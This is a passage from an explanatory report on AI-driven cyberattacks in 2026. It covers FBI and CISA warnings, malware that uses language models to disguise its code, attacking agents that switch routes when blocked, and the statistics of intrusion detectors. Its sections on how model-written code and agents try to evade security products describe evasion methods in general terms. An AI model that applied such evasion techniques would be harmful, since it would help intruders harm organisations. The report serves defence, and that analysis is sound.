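The FBI issued its first warning about ARTEX on 13 November. It listed ten affected sectors, repeated the figure of under three hours, and warned that people with little technical skill could now run complicated attacks on several targets at once. The campaigns with the most published detail don't show whether unskilled people can do this, because state-linked groups with years of experience ran them.

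By the end of November, other agencies were reporting cases. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) covers a CISA alert that named five frameworks, including ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and considered that the frameworks changed the speed and scale of attacks rather than the tactics. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Canadian officials described incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged cloud access in under three hours.

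The FBI's second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, covers the whole class of tools and describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not a system more capable than any person. It also dates the campaigns to October at the latest, adds law enforcement to the list of targets, and gives advice on containing intruders automatically.

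The FBI and CISA warnings are good evidence that such attacks are happening in the United States and that the agencies consider them serious. They can't be used to calculate how common the attacks are or how often they succeed, because neither agency has published a count of incidents and CISA did not separate attempts from break-ins.

The November warning came out during a run of outages at Microsoft, American airports and large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported that officials had linked none of these outages to ARTEX, and that several had ordinary technical causes.

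Firms that investigate breaches told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen between 30% and 100% more of them over the previous month than a year earlier. AI may well account for part of the increase, but the figures cover all breaches, whether or not attackers used AI, and each firm counted only those among its own clients.

### How far to trust the figures

A security company's attack data comes from its own customers. CrowdStrike has software on its customers' machines, while Microsoft runs a cloud service, so Microsoft's best-documented case is unsurprisingly about cloud sign-ins. The number of attacks a company sees also depends on how many customers it has. If a vendor grows from 1,000 customers to 1,500, and attackers target 5% of them in both years, its count rises from 50 to 75, which could be reported as a 50% increase in attacks even though no customer was at greater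 risk.

CrowdStrike reports that attacks by groups using AI rose by 89% in 2025. That figure depends on which groups CrowdStrike classifies as AI users, as well as on any growth in its customer base. If a group starts using a chatbot to write emails, CrowdStrike could count all of that group's attacks, even if AI made no difference to most of them. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that defenders can now assume every attacker uses AI in some way. If he is right, a count of attacks by AI users will soon include every attack.

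Victims often can't tell from their logs whether an attacker used AI. In the Kaspersky case, the model ran on the attackers' server, and the program on the victim's machine carried out the commands it received. The logs would record those commands but not what had written them. Several of the most detailed accounts come from companies that could see the attackers' side. Anthropic had the attackers' conversations with its model, CrowdStrike found an exposed controller, and Sophos found an attacker's laboratory.

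The FBI lists some signs that an AI agent may be at work, including rapid decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords. A well-written script can produce some of these signs. An agent that waits between steps, or a person who types the commands an agent suggests, might produce none. Investigators who rely on speed to recognise AI will therefore count some slow AI-run intrusions as human and overestimate how fast AI-run intrusions usually are.

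The most widely repeated figures are for the fastest cases, such as 27 seconds, 15 minutes and under three hours. A record can fall without attackers getting any faster, simply because somebody has observed more intrusions. Suppose that breakout times follow an exponential distribution, like the server lifetimes earlier, with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes. The fastest of n intrusions will then take, on average,

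29 minutes ÷ n

If breakout times follow an exponential distribution with a median of 20 minutes, the fastest of 64 intrusions will take about 27 seconds on average, the same as CrowdStrike's record. The fastest of 640 will take less than three seconds, even though the typical intrusion is no faster. Real breakout times won't follow this distribution exactly, and some criminals may be much faster than others, but defenders can learn very little about what to expect from a record unless they know how many cases it came from.

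The record is still useful in one way, because if an intruder has once gained deep access in 15 minutes, the pump maker can't assume that an hour is always enough time to respond. To estimate how often an hour would be enough, it needs the full distribution of times. The average of 29 minutes for criminals is a better starting point for that than any of the records.

The company can also keep its own figures, so that it doesn't depend on when a vendor starts and stops timing. For each incident, including those found in tests, it can record when the attacker first tried to get in, gained access, reached a second machine and obtained administrator privileges, and when somebody at the company noticed and acted. It should also mark which of these times are guesses. It can then calculate breakout time or the time to privileged access in the same way for every incident and compare the results.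 It can record separately whether the intruder used AI, though the most common entry will probably be "unknown".

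## Judging whether AI makes intruders better at avoiding detection

An intruder who works faster is not necessarily harder to detect. A machine that makes thousands of attempts may be easier to notice, because it leaves thousands of records. Whether AI helps intruders avoid detection depends on what it lets them change: how their code looks, their route through a network, or the technique itself. Each change defeats a different defence, as these invented examples from the pump maker show.

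| What changes | Example at the pump maker | Defence that fails | Defence that may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The same backdoor arrives in a file with different contents | File hashes and byte patterns | A rule about what the backdoor does |
| Route | The intruder reaches the design server from a storage device instead of an engineer's computer | A block on the first path | The drawing limit, which applies whatever the route |
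| Technique | The intruder takes the drawings from a backup without opening them on the server | The drawing limit | A rule about large amounts of data leaving the network |

A headline about AI malware that evades defences could refer to any of these rows. If it refers to the first row, the pump maker has reason to worry about its antivirus program but no new reason to worry about the drawing limit.

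### Code that looks different

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed four malware families in which a language model helps disguise the code, and described such work as "often experimental". One of them, PROMPTFLUX, requests code from Google's Gemini model while running and uses the reply to change itself. If it worked reliably, a fingerprint taken from one copy would not match the next.

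HONESTCUE, which Google's analysts saw in September 2025, also contacts Gemini while running. It sends a fixed request, receives source code, and uses that code to fetch and start another program. This stage runs in memory and leaves no file on the disk for a scanner to check. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it suspected one person or a small team was still trying out the idea. The samples showed small, incremental changes, and a single VirusTotal user had submitted them, perhaps to test antivirus products.

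The two Google reports differ on whether HONESTCUE modifies itself. The May report describes it as requesting disguises for this purpose. The February report contrasts it with PROMPTFLUX, which does modify itself, and analyses the samples in more detail, so it is probably right. The difference matters to defenders because, if HONESTCUE does not modify itself, a signature for the launcher can keep working even though the code it receives varies.

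CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM were past the experimental stage, because intruders with suspected links to Russia used them against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain model-written decoy code whose only purpose is to make the program look ordinary. CANFAIL's source code still contains comments, apparently from the model, explaining that certain blocks are unused. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Few legitimate programs need to repeat that check so often, so analysts can search for the repetition to detect the malware, at least until the attackers ask for different decoy code.

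| Malware family | What the model wrote | When | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Changes to the program's own code | While the program ran | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Code that fetches and starts another program | While the program ran | Probably a proof of concept |
| CANFAIL | Decoy code | Before the attack | Used against Ukrainian organisations |
| LONGSTREAM | Decoy code | Before the attack | Used against Ukrainian organisations |

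In the two families that intruders are known to have used, the model was used only before the attack began. Four families are too few to establish a pattern, but there are practical reasons to expect one. Malware that needs a commercial model while running depends on an account the provider can close. It may also have to carry its request with it, and a signature can match a fixed request as easily as any other string. On the other hand, a connection to a popular AI service looks much like an employee's normal use of that service, and Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks HONESTCUE's design was partly meant to weaken network detection.

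Attackers can also use AI to help disguise where their traffic comes from. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay devices. Such a network makes a list of hostile addresses less useful. Volt Typhoon's hijacked routers had the same effect, without any reported help from AI.

It is hard to tell from these cases how well the disguises worked, because a family whose disguise worked perfectly would not be on the list. Analysts have examined all four families, so somebody detected each of them.

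### Another route when one fails

When a step failed, the agents in Vapor Panda's campaign read the result and chose a different next step. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an earlier case, in which a suspected Chinese group used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. One agent kept a record of the target's exposed systems and switched between tools based on its own reasoning. This was mostly reconnaissance, so it shows an agent choosing where to look, but not how it would respond if a defender blocked it.

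Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency reported a more complete case in a bulletin on 23 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own*, a coordinating agent gave five others tasks ranging from reconnaissance to keeping access. The agents reached their final targets through the compromised systems of other organisations, so a target that looked up the source of the connection would have found one of those organisations.

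Persistence of this kind is different from stealth. Suppose there are six ways to reach the pump maker's design server. The company has closed five and gets an alert whenever somebody tries one of them, but it has overlooked the sixth. A person who tries two routes at random and then gives up finds the open one a third of the time and sets off 1.5 alerts on average. An agent that tries routes until one works always finds it and sets off 2.5 alerts on average. Each intruder has a five in six chance of setting off at least one alert. The agent is no better hidden than the person, but it is three times as likely to get in if nobody reads the alerts.

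The example assumes the agent picks routes at random. A good model would presumably start with the route that seemed most likely to work, and would set off fewer alerts if that route was open. It might also do worse than chance, because a company is most likely to have closed the obvious routes.

PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security firm ESET discovered, is sometimes mentioned alongside these agents, although it works by navigating a phone's screen. It sends a Gemini model a description of what is on the screen and a goal, and the model replies with the next action, such as a tap or a swipe. Early reports described PROMPTSPY using this method to stay in the phone's list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the goal is supplied separately from the rest of the request, and concluded that the designers probably intended other uses too.

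Asking a model which buttons to press mainly makes PROMPTSPY more reliable, because a program with fixed instructions would fail on a phone whose buttons are in different places. There is less reason to think it makes the program harder to find. Google's built-in protection for Android recognises the known versions. Nobody can predict which buttons the model will choose, but the program that presses them can still match a signature.

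### What CISA and the Italian agency reported about techniques

On 30 November 2026, CISA stated that agentic offensive frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use, or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks, which raises both the number of organisations attacked and "the variety of attack paths pursued".

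A week earlier, the Italian agency had reported that agents can adapt their own modules during an attack, and can even write malicious code in real time to get past defences (Sky TG24, *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI*, 2026). This sounds new, and Faisal reports that the agents did write such code to avoid the security software on victims' machines.

These news accounts of the bulletin differ in an important way, because an agent that can write evasive code may never have done so against a real victim. Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* describes the same arrangement of a coordinator and five agents but does not mention evasive code. None of the three accounts names the security product or reports whether the code got past it. The Italian finding is therefore reasonable evidence that agents try to evade security products, but weak evidence that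 they succeed.

The two agencies largely agree if "technique" has its ATT&CK meaning. Disguising malicious code is a technique that attackers used long before language models, and criminals could already pay a crypting service to do it. An agent that writes its own disguise during an intrusion is using an old technique in a new way.

The Italian account and CISA's sentence are harder to reconcile on procedures. Code that an agent writes for one machine would probably count as a new procedure in ATT&CK, even when the technique is old. If the Italian account is right, CISA's sentence is too strong when read literally. But people often use "tactics, techniques, and procedures" as a stock phrase for attackers' behaviour in general, and CISA may have meant only that. CISA was also describing incidents in the United States, and may not have seen what the Italians saw.

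The disagreement over procedures matters because detection rules often match procedures. Uetz and colleagues evaded many Sigma rules by changing only the wording of commands. Even if CISA is right that the techniques are the same, many of the pump maker's rules might no longer fire, and a chart of the ATT&CK techniques the company covers would not change.

CISA's statement about vulnerabilities has a similar limit. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, and concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit it. The exploit script included an invented severity score. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second sign-in step. The criminals planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's discovery may have stopped them.

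The case doesn't contradict CISA, which was describing what it had seen agentic frameworks do. Exploiting a flaw is also an old technique. But signatures for known exploits could not have covered this one, so an intruder using an old technique would still have had an exploit the defender had never seen.

CISA's statement also describes 2026 and may not stay true. Attackers who ran ARTEX often used low-cost models. If stronger models become as cheap, an intruder may be able to afford research that now requires a specialist, and some of it might produce a technique that ATT&CK does not list.

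### What a test of stealth would have to measure

Researchers can test an AI agent by having it attack a simulated company network. If nobody is defending the network, an agent that takes it over in every run has shown that it can break in, but not that it can do so unnoticed, because a run that would have set off 100 alerts counts as much as one that would have set off none.

To measure stealth, researchers would need to repeat such a test with detection switched on, and have skilled people attempt the same task on the same network. They would need to record how much each intruder had achieved by the time a defender could have acted, as well as the number of alerts. Suppose a person sets off 12 alerts spread evenly over three days, while an agent sets off 30 in one hour (invented figures). Although the agent sets off more alerts, an analyst who reads them once a day would see four of the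 person's alerts with two days of the intrusion left, but would see the agent's 30 only after it had finished.

For now, most evidence of noise comes from real campaigns. Nearly all of Storm-0940's sign-in activity consisted of lockouts, which are very conspicuous. CISA advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools. According to Punto Informatico, the Italian agency also recommends checking how often programs call each other's interfaces. The agencies presumably give this advice because the intrusions they investigated showed these signs. But victims are most likely to report loud intrusions, so this evidence would miss a quiet agent. In Kaspersky's case, the attackers did nothing for two weeks, so agents may not always be loud and fast.

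A test of code disguised by a model would need a different design. Researchers could take 100 malicious programs, disguise one copy of each with a model and another with an ordinary disguising tool, and scan them all with the same product. They would also have to run every file to check that it still works, since a disguise can break the program. The results in the table are invented.

| Disguise | Files that still work | Working files the product misses | Share of working files missed | Share of all 100 files |
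|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 70 | 35 | 50% | 35% |
| Ordinary tool | 95 | 38 | 40% | 38% |

The model looks better in one column and worse in the other, but with so few files the differences could be chance. Which column matters more depends on where the attacker uses the disguise. An attacker with a private laboratory, like the one Sophos found, can easily discard broken files, so the share of working files matters more. An agent that writes code on the victim's machine cannot test it privately first. A broken file there wastes an attempt and may crash or raise an alert, so the share of all files is the better guide to the cases the Italian agency described.

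A detection rate from such a test would apply only to the product tested, at the time of the test, and to the stage the researchers scanned. A program that gets past a file scanner may still be stopped by software that monitors its behaviour.

### Old methods or a new problem

Actual break-ins provide good evidence for the view that AI only speeds up known methods. Switzerland's cyber security centre reported its first attacks by AI agents in November. In every case it knew of, the agents had got in through weak passwords or known flaws in exposed systems, according to Faisal. Fixing both would have stopped those attacks, whether a person or an AI was running them.

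Human skill still matters a great deal. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent found targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from exploitation that the attacker did by hand. In *keep going bro youve got this*, Cisco's threat research team, Talos, examined traces left by attackers who used AI and found that their results depended heavily on the skill they already had. Novices could produce malicious tools of limited use, while advanced users got sophisticated results.

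On this view, the evasion is old too. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, random changes made without a language model got past Android detectors 59% of the time. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February that it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI malware. That assessment may have changed, since its November update is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, but agents can become much more common without becoming harder to detect.

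Someone who accepts all of this can still argue that AI is a new problem for fixed rules. Signatures depend on attackers reusing things, which the SolarWinds intruders went to great effort to avoid. If a model can do most of the same work for a few dollars, an ordinary criminal can do what only a patient state group could before, and an indicator found at one victim will less often help protect the next. Sky TG24 reports a related point from the Italian agency, that AI agents let fairly disorganised attackers reach a level of effectiveness that used to depend on skilled operators.

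A simple calculation shows when cheap variation matters. Suppose each new version of an attack has a 10% chance of getting past a fixed rule. If a version fails, the company has some chance, q, of noticing the failure and shutting the intruder out. An attempt can therefore succeed, with probability 0.10, or end the attack, with probability 0.90 × q. Otherwise the intruder simply tries again. An intruder with unlimited versions eventually succeeds with probability

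0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × q)

An intruder who can make only five versions has a lower chance of success, equal to the sum of the chances of succeeding on the first to the fifth attempt. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that the company acts on a failed attempt (q) | Success with five versions | Success with unlimited versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, as in a private laboratory | 41% | 100% |
| 5% | 37% | 69% |
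| 50% | 18% | 18% |

Against a company that rarely acts on failed attempts, unlimited versions almost double the intruder's chance of success, even though every version uses the same technique. The extra versions barely help against a company that acts on half of those attempts, because the attack usually ends before the intruder needs a sixth version. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right about different companies. AI that only speeds up known methods is a serious new problem for a company whose rules block things but where nobody reviews what was blocked.

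The column for unlimited versions is probably too pessimistic for the defender. It gives each version a separate 10% chance, but versions from one model may share whatever the rule recognises. If a rule detects the connection that a backdoor must make, 1,000 rewrites of the file will all fail. The formula also uses the same q for every attempt, but a burst of failures is more likely to get attention than a single one. A very fast agent could have the opposite effect if it makes its tenth attempt before anybody responds to the first.

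For the pump maker, the argument that easy variation helps intruders is strongest for its antivirus program and its lists of hashes. Attackers can practise against the program in private, where q is zero, and a tiny change to a file defeats a hash. The argument is weakest for the drawing limit, because an intruder who wants 20,000 drawings still has to obtain that many, however often a model rewrites the backdoor.

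There is little evidence so far that AI changes attackers' techniques themselves. Attackers have used AI in real operations to change how code looks, but nobody can calculate from those cases how much harder the code became to detect. Agents that change their route are also in use, and they seem to gain more from persistence than from stealth. Defenders who have to choose would do better to plan for more versions of familiar attacks than for a new kind of attack.

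### Whether an agent learns from earlier intrusions

Reports that AI attackers "learn" can mean either that an agent re-plans during an intrusion or that its underlying model changes. An agent that re-plans uses the result of its last step to choose the next, but the model stays the same. What the agent has found out exists only in the text it is working from, so the next intrusion starts without that knowledge unless somebody has kept the record.

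When attackers train a model on earlier intrusions, they change the numbers that determine its output. The model would then begin a new intrusion already more likely to take actions that had gone undetected elsewhere, even if nobody had saved notes on the earlier ones.

Attackers can also give a model reference material without retraining it. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw some attackers experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 vulnerabilities that a Chinese bug-reporting platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. Supplying this material steers a model to analyse code more like an experienced specialist. The collection is for finding flaws, not for avoiding detection, but it shows that an unchanged model can apply knowledge from old cases to new ones.

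The FBI's published account of ARTEX fits re-planning better than training. The framework relies on other companies' models, so using it does not by itself train anything. Vapor Panda's operators could presumably have kept their agents' shared graph to use against later targets. An attacker could also train an openly available model privately, which a victim would find hard to detect.

In laboratory experiments by McFadden and colleagues, practice on a substitute detector raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but Anderson and colleagues saw little or no benefit from training. These experiments tested changes to files, and an intruder moving through a whole network gets much less frequent and less reliable feedback. An intruder who loses access may not know which of the last 50 actions caused it, or whether the victim had restarted a machine.

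A trained model would be most useful against defences that many victims share. If thousands of companies run the same antivirus program with the same settings, a lesson from one applies to the rest. The pump maker's limit of 500 drawings an hour is specific to that company, so training on a hundred other intrusions would not teach a model to stop at 499. The model might well have learned to copy slowly everywhere, however, which would keep it under the limit anyway.

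After a second intrusion, the company may be able to tell whether the intruder kept anything from the first. An intruder that sets off the same alert again probably kept nothing, or did not know what had given it away. If it avoids that alert from its first hour, something carried over, but the company cannot tell from the logs whether that was a trained model, a saved file or a person's memory.

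## Choosing what to monitor besides signatures

If attackers can produce new versions of familiar attacks with little effort, defenders should also monitor things that a rewrite doesn't change. The pump maker could add three kinds of monitoring to its 200 detection rules. Anomaly detection learns what activity is normal and raises an alert when activity deviates from it. A provenance graph records which processes, files and network connections acted on which others, and a detector can search it for unusual links. A decoy is an account, file or machine that no legitimate user has a reason to touch.

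| Option | What it catches | What it costs | How an adaptive attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on techniques | Known ways of doing something, whatever the malware | Staff to write, test and update every rule | Does the same thing in a way the rule doesn't describe |
| Anomaly detection | Anything new or rare on this network, including new attacks | Many false alarms, and retraining when people's work changes | Imitates normal activity, or is already inside when the learning starts |
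| Provenance graphs | Unusual chains of actions, even if each action looks harmless | Detailed logs from every machine, computing power and skilled analysts | Makes the attack's surroundings look ordinary |
| Decoys | Intruders who explore | Little to run, but they must look real and stay secret | Takes only what is known to be real |

According to *APT-MCL* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), rules are accurate, fast and easy to understand, but they depend on expert knowledge and go out of date as attackers change. The other three options don't need a description of the attack in advance.

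### CISA's three signs

In its alert of 30 November 2026 about agentic offensive frameworks, CISA recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that departs from a system's normal operations.

A simple rule can detect disabled security software by alerting staff to investigate when the software stops reporting but the computer is still using the network. The rule checks for network activity because a computer that sends nothing at all may just be asleep or switched off. Intruders can avoid this alert by leaving the software running, or by working from a firewall or storage device that never had it.

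Detecting bursts requires a threshold, such as the pump maker's 500 drawings an hour. An attacker can stay below it by telling an agent to work slowly. The slower pace helps the defender a little, because the agent attacks fewer targets and people have more time to notice it.

Outgoing traffic may be the most useful thing for the pump maker to monitor, because stolen drawings have to leave the network. Monitoring works best on machines that normally connect to only a few addresses. If a storage device normally connects only to the backup service and its manufacturer's update server, a connection to any other address is worth investigating. The same rule would be useless on a designer's laptop, which contacts new websites every day. An intruder might also send the drawings through an online service that the company already uses.

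CISA also advises companies to copy their logs to a separate, monitored system that protects the logs from tampering. Every option in the table except decoys depends heavily on those logs, and groups like Volt Typhoon selectively delete them.

### Learning what is normal

According to Goyal, Han and colleagues in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, an early detector called the Forrest IDS set the pattern for anomaly detection on computers. It monitored a stream of events and tried to separate typical from unusual behaviour. Such a detector needs no examples of attacks, so it can in principle catch one that nobody has seen before.

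But unusual activity is often harmless. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on data from customers of a large technology company's security services. They sorted the false alarms into three types. Some came from activity the detector had seen only rarely, such as a Windows process running more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others came from new activity, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. The rest came from changes in details like file names and network addresses.

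Activity on real computers is also less predictable than in the test data researchers normally use. In that data, over 96% of processes had fewer than 20% unfamiliar log entries. On one real computer, only about 65% did, and for about 20% of processes every entry was unfamiliar.

An intruder may also be present while the detector is learning. In one of Xiao and colleagues' cases, an attacker who was stealing information had broken in before anyone installed a detector, so the "normal" training data included the theft. The detector Nodlink still flagged nearly all of the malicious processes, because they were rare even in that data. It also raised about 1,540 false alarms in a day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts were real.

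### Why most alerts are false

Even a seemingly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On average, it raises 9.9 real alerts and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

so only about 1% of its alerts are real (9.9 ÷ 1,010). The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, to intrusion detection in 2000. The fallacy is to assume that a detector that catches 99% of attacks must be right about 99% of its alerts, without considering how rare attacks are.

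Catching more attacks would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 10 malicious events would add only 0.1 real alerts a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) write in *Cutting the Fuse* that, in their experience, a typical large company gets thousands of alerts a day and a team of ten can properly handle about 300. If such a team opened 300 of the 1,010 alerts at random, it would have a 97% chance of opening at least one real alert. Recognising a real alert would be harder, because the team would open about 100 false alarms for each one.

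### How a provenance-graph detector works

The pump maker's document viewer opens files all day, and its administrators often run command programs. Neither activity is suspicious by itself, but the sequence is suspicious if the viewer opens an attachment and then starts a command program that reads 200 drawings and connects to an unfamiliar address. A provenance graph links those events even if days pass between them.

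Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *Orthrus*, presented a detector that works on such graphs. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain its main steps:

1. Orthrus turns each process, file and network connection in the logs into a node, and each action into a link. If a web server reads a page and sends it to a visitor, the graph has one link from the server to the page and another to the visitor's address. Orthrus removes redundant links but keeps the order of events.
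2. It converts the text attached to each node, such as a file path or command, into a list of numbers. Text with a similar meaning should get similar numbers.
3. It learns normal structure from harmless activity. A neural network considers two linked nodes and their recent neighbours, and predicts what kind of action links them, such as reading or sending.
4. It makes the same kind of prediction for new activity. A large error means that the action is unlike what usually happens between such nodes, so the nodes get a high score.
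5. It takes the highest score from a separate sample of harmless activity as the threshold. It divides the nodes above the threshold into two groups and reports the more abnormal one.
6. It traces causes and effects from the reported nodes to reconstruct the rest of the attack.

The graph can also help with searches for known behaviour. *PROHUNTER* (Qiu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for parts of the graph that resemble attacks in published reports. The system found every attack in its tests, with an average false-alarm rate below 1%, but it relies on intruders' core tactics still matching the reports.

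ProHunter needs only 3 to 25 megabytes a day to store its graphs, partly because it replaces names with broad categories. If each of the pump maker's 400 computers needed 25 megabytes a day, a year of graphs would take up about 3.7 terabytes. Detectors that learn can require more computation. Bilot and Pasquier say real-time detection is difficult because a system like Orthrus would have to repeat its calculation after every event.

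### The results reported for Orthrus

Jiang and colleagues tested Orthrus on six datasets from two-week exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised to imitate APTs. Before the reconstruction step, Orthrus flagged at least one node from every attack and raised fewer false alarms than the five detectors they compared it with.

They also counted malicious nodes more strictly than earlier studies. In the E3-CADETS dataset, they identified 68 malicious nodes among 268,153. Some earlier studies had also counted everything within two links of an attack, which gave 12,852, so a detector could get credit for flagging thousands of harmless nodes. Even by the strict count, malicious nodes were fairly common in the test data, at between one in 2,700 and one in 25,000.

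Bilot and Pasquier later found that Velox, a much simpler detector that considers only the two nodes at either end of a link, did as well as Orthrus. They measured attack detection precision (ADP), which is 1 if a detector finds every attack without false alarms and close to 0 if it finds attacks only along with many false alarms. Both detectors had nearly perfect scores on E3-CADETS. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025), a simple neural network matched the best available results on five of seven DARPA datasets. Bilot and Pasquier suspect that the data may be too easy, because the exercises used artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks.

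### What the 2026 audit found

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited nine published detectors of this kind. Its most striking example is ThreaTrace, an older system that raised 994 alarms on E3-CADETS. Only seven of those alarms were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own list marked as malicious, so its precision in the usual sense, the share of alerts that are right, was 0.7%. Its precision was 93.8% under a scoring method that gives credit for malicious nodes near an alarm.

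The audit also found that four of the nine programs, including Orthrus and Velox, used the correct answers for the test data to choose which trained version or threshold to report. A company can't do this, because nobody can give it a list of next month's attacks. Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of each detector and compared the average ADP with and without this advantage:

| Detector and dataset | Version chosen using the answers | Final version, chosen without them |
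|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, E3-CADETS | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Velox, E3-CADETS | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Orthrus, E3-THEIA | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Velox, E3-THEIA | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The scores fell by 44% to 52%, but the better detector on each dataset stayed the same. Even the higher figures are well below the nearly perfect scores reported earlier, partly because they are averages over 40 copies rather than results for the best one. High scores are still possible, since Velox reached 1.00 on E3-CADETS with a different way of converting names into numbers. Moon and colleagues also found a programming error that gave Velox information about how many links each node had. This error weakens its designers' conclusion that names and other text were enough to detect the attacks.

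An average ADP is a poor guide to how long an analyst would have to search. One copy of Orthrus had an ADP of 0.50, but the first node from one of the attacks was 6,754th on its list. A team checking 300 nodes a day in order would reach it on day 23.

The way Orthrus sets its threshold can also cause trouble. Suppose the harmless sample contains N nodes, and new harmless activity follows the same pattern. A new node is then as likely as any of the others to have the highest score, so the chance that it raises a false alarm is

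1 ÷ (N + 1)

A sample of about 100,000 nodes would give the false-alarm rate that the earlier example needed, one in 100,000. A smaller sample gives a higher rate. When Moon and colleagues used only part of one detector's sample, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

Detectors can raise many false alarms when people's activity changes. Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors on a computer whose activity changed every day. Over a week, three of them wrongly flagged more than 23% of harmless items, while Orthrus flagged fewer than 1%. But Orthrus found none of the 16 malicious nodes in an information theft attack. In another attack, which used cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency, it flagged an average of nine malicious nodes out of 31,729, along with nine harmless ones. Nine correct alerts could still be enough to start an investigation. Two attacks are too few to rank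 the detectors, and the researchers used the default settings, which may not have suited this data.

A much simpler method can outperform learned detectors. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) listed the program names and locations seen during training and raised an alert for any process not on the list. At the chosen thresholds, this method scored higher than all four learned detectors on four DARPA datasets, using a measure that combines precision with the share of malicious processes found. But its results were still far from good. On the Theia dataset, about 18% of its alerts were right and it found about 60% of the malicious processes. On Cadets, it found only about 1%.

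Guerra and colleagues' own detector, Theseus, could beat the list on Theia with a lower threshold, but they found this by trying different thresholds on the test data. They don't recommend the list as a defence on its own, since an intruder living off the land runs programs that are already on it. The pump maker can use such a list as an easy standard of comparison. A vendor selling a graph detector should be able to show that it finds more than the list does on the company's own logs.

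### When combining signals helps

Suppose the company adds a second detector as accurate as the one in the million-event example, and raises an alert only when both flag an event. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, false alarms fall from 1,000 a day to about one.

| When an alert appears | Real alerts | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector flags the event | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
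| Both flag it, with independent mistakes | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Both flag it, and share half their false alarms | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |
| Either flags it, with independent mistakes | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Both would have to flag it, but the intruder evades one | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The independence of detectors matters more than their number. If an administrator does something unusual while repairing a server, two detectors that look for unusual activity will probably both react. Requiring both to react before raising an alert also makes evasion easier, because an intruder has to get past only one of them.

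*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes a system that raises an alert when at least four of seven detectors agree. In the eight alerts for which the paper gives votes, the six real ones got five votes each, and the two false alarms got five and six. Requiring six votes would therefore have removed every real alert and kept one false alarm. Eight alerts are too few to judge the system, but they show that most of the detectors can agree on a false alarm.

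Combining different kinds of detector can catch a wider range of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector ThreaTrace scored 0.965 on DARPA's data but only 0.242 on Lv and colleagues' ransomware data. Lv and colleagues therefore combine a model that analyses how a program is linked to its surroundings with one that detects sensitive actions, such as reading confidential files. Ransomware stands out because it changes a huge number of files, whereas a spy may open only a few important ones.

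A company can also combine alerts from the same computer. Suppose the 1,000 daily false alarms are spread randomly over the pump maker's 400 computers, an average of 2.5 each, while all 10 malicious events happen on one computer. If analysts look only at computers with at least 10 alerts in a day, they will find the intrusion about 99% of the time and investigate an uninfected computer only about once every nine days. This works much less well if a few programmers cause most of the false alarms, and an intruder can defeat it by spreading the 10 events over several computers or weeks.

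Grouping similar alerts saves work too. In the cryptocurrency case, Nodlink produced 67,146 alerts, but they involved only 433 different programs and other items, of which 112 were malicious. Xiao and colleagues also grouped processes that behaved alike, which cut the manual work by about two-thirds. Their method treats frequent behaviour as harmless, so it might discard an attack that repeats the same action many times.

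A security team can miss even a correct combined alert. Moon and colleagues simulated a team that accepted at most ten alerts in a given period. In one case, four of five trained copies of a detector agreed on the malicious activity, but the team had already accepted ten earlier alerts.

### Intruders who imitate normal activity

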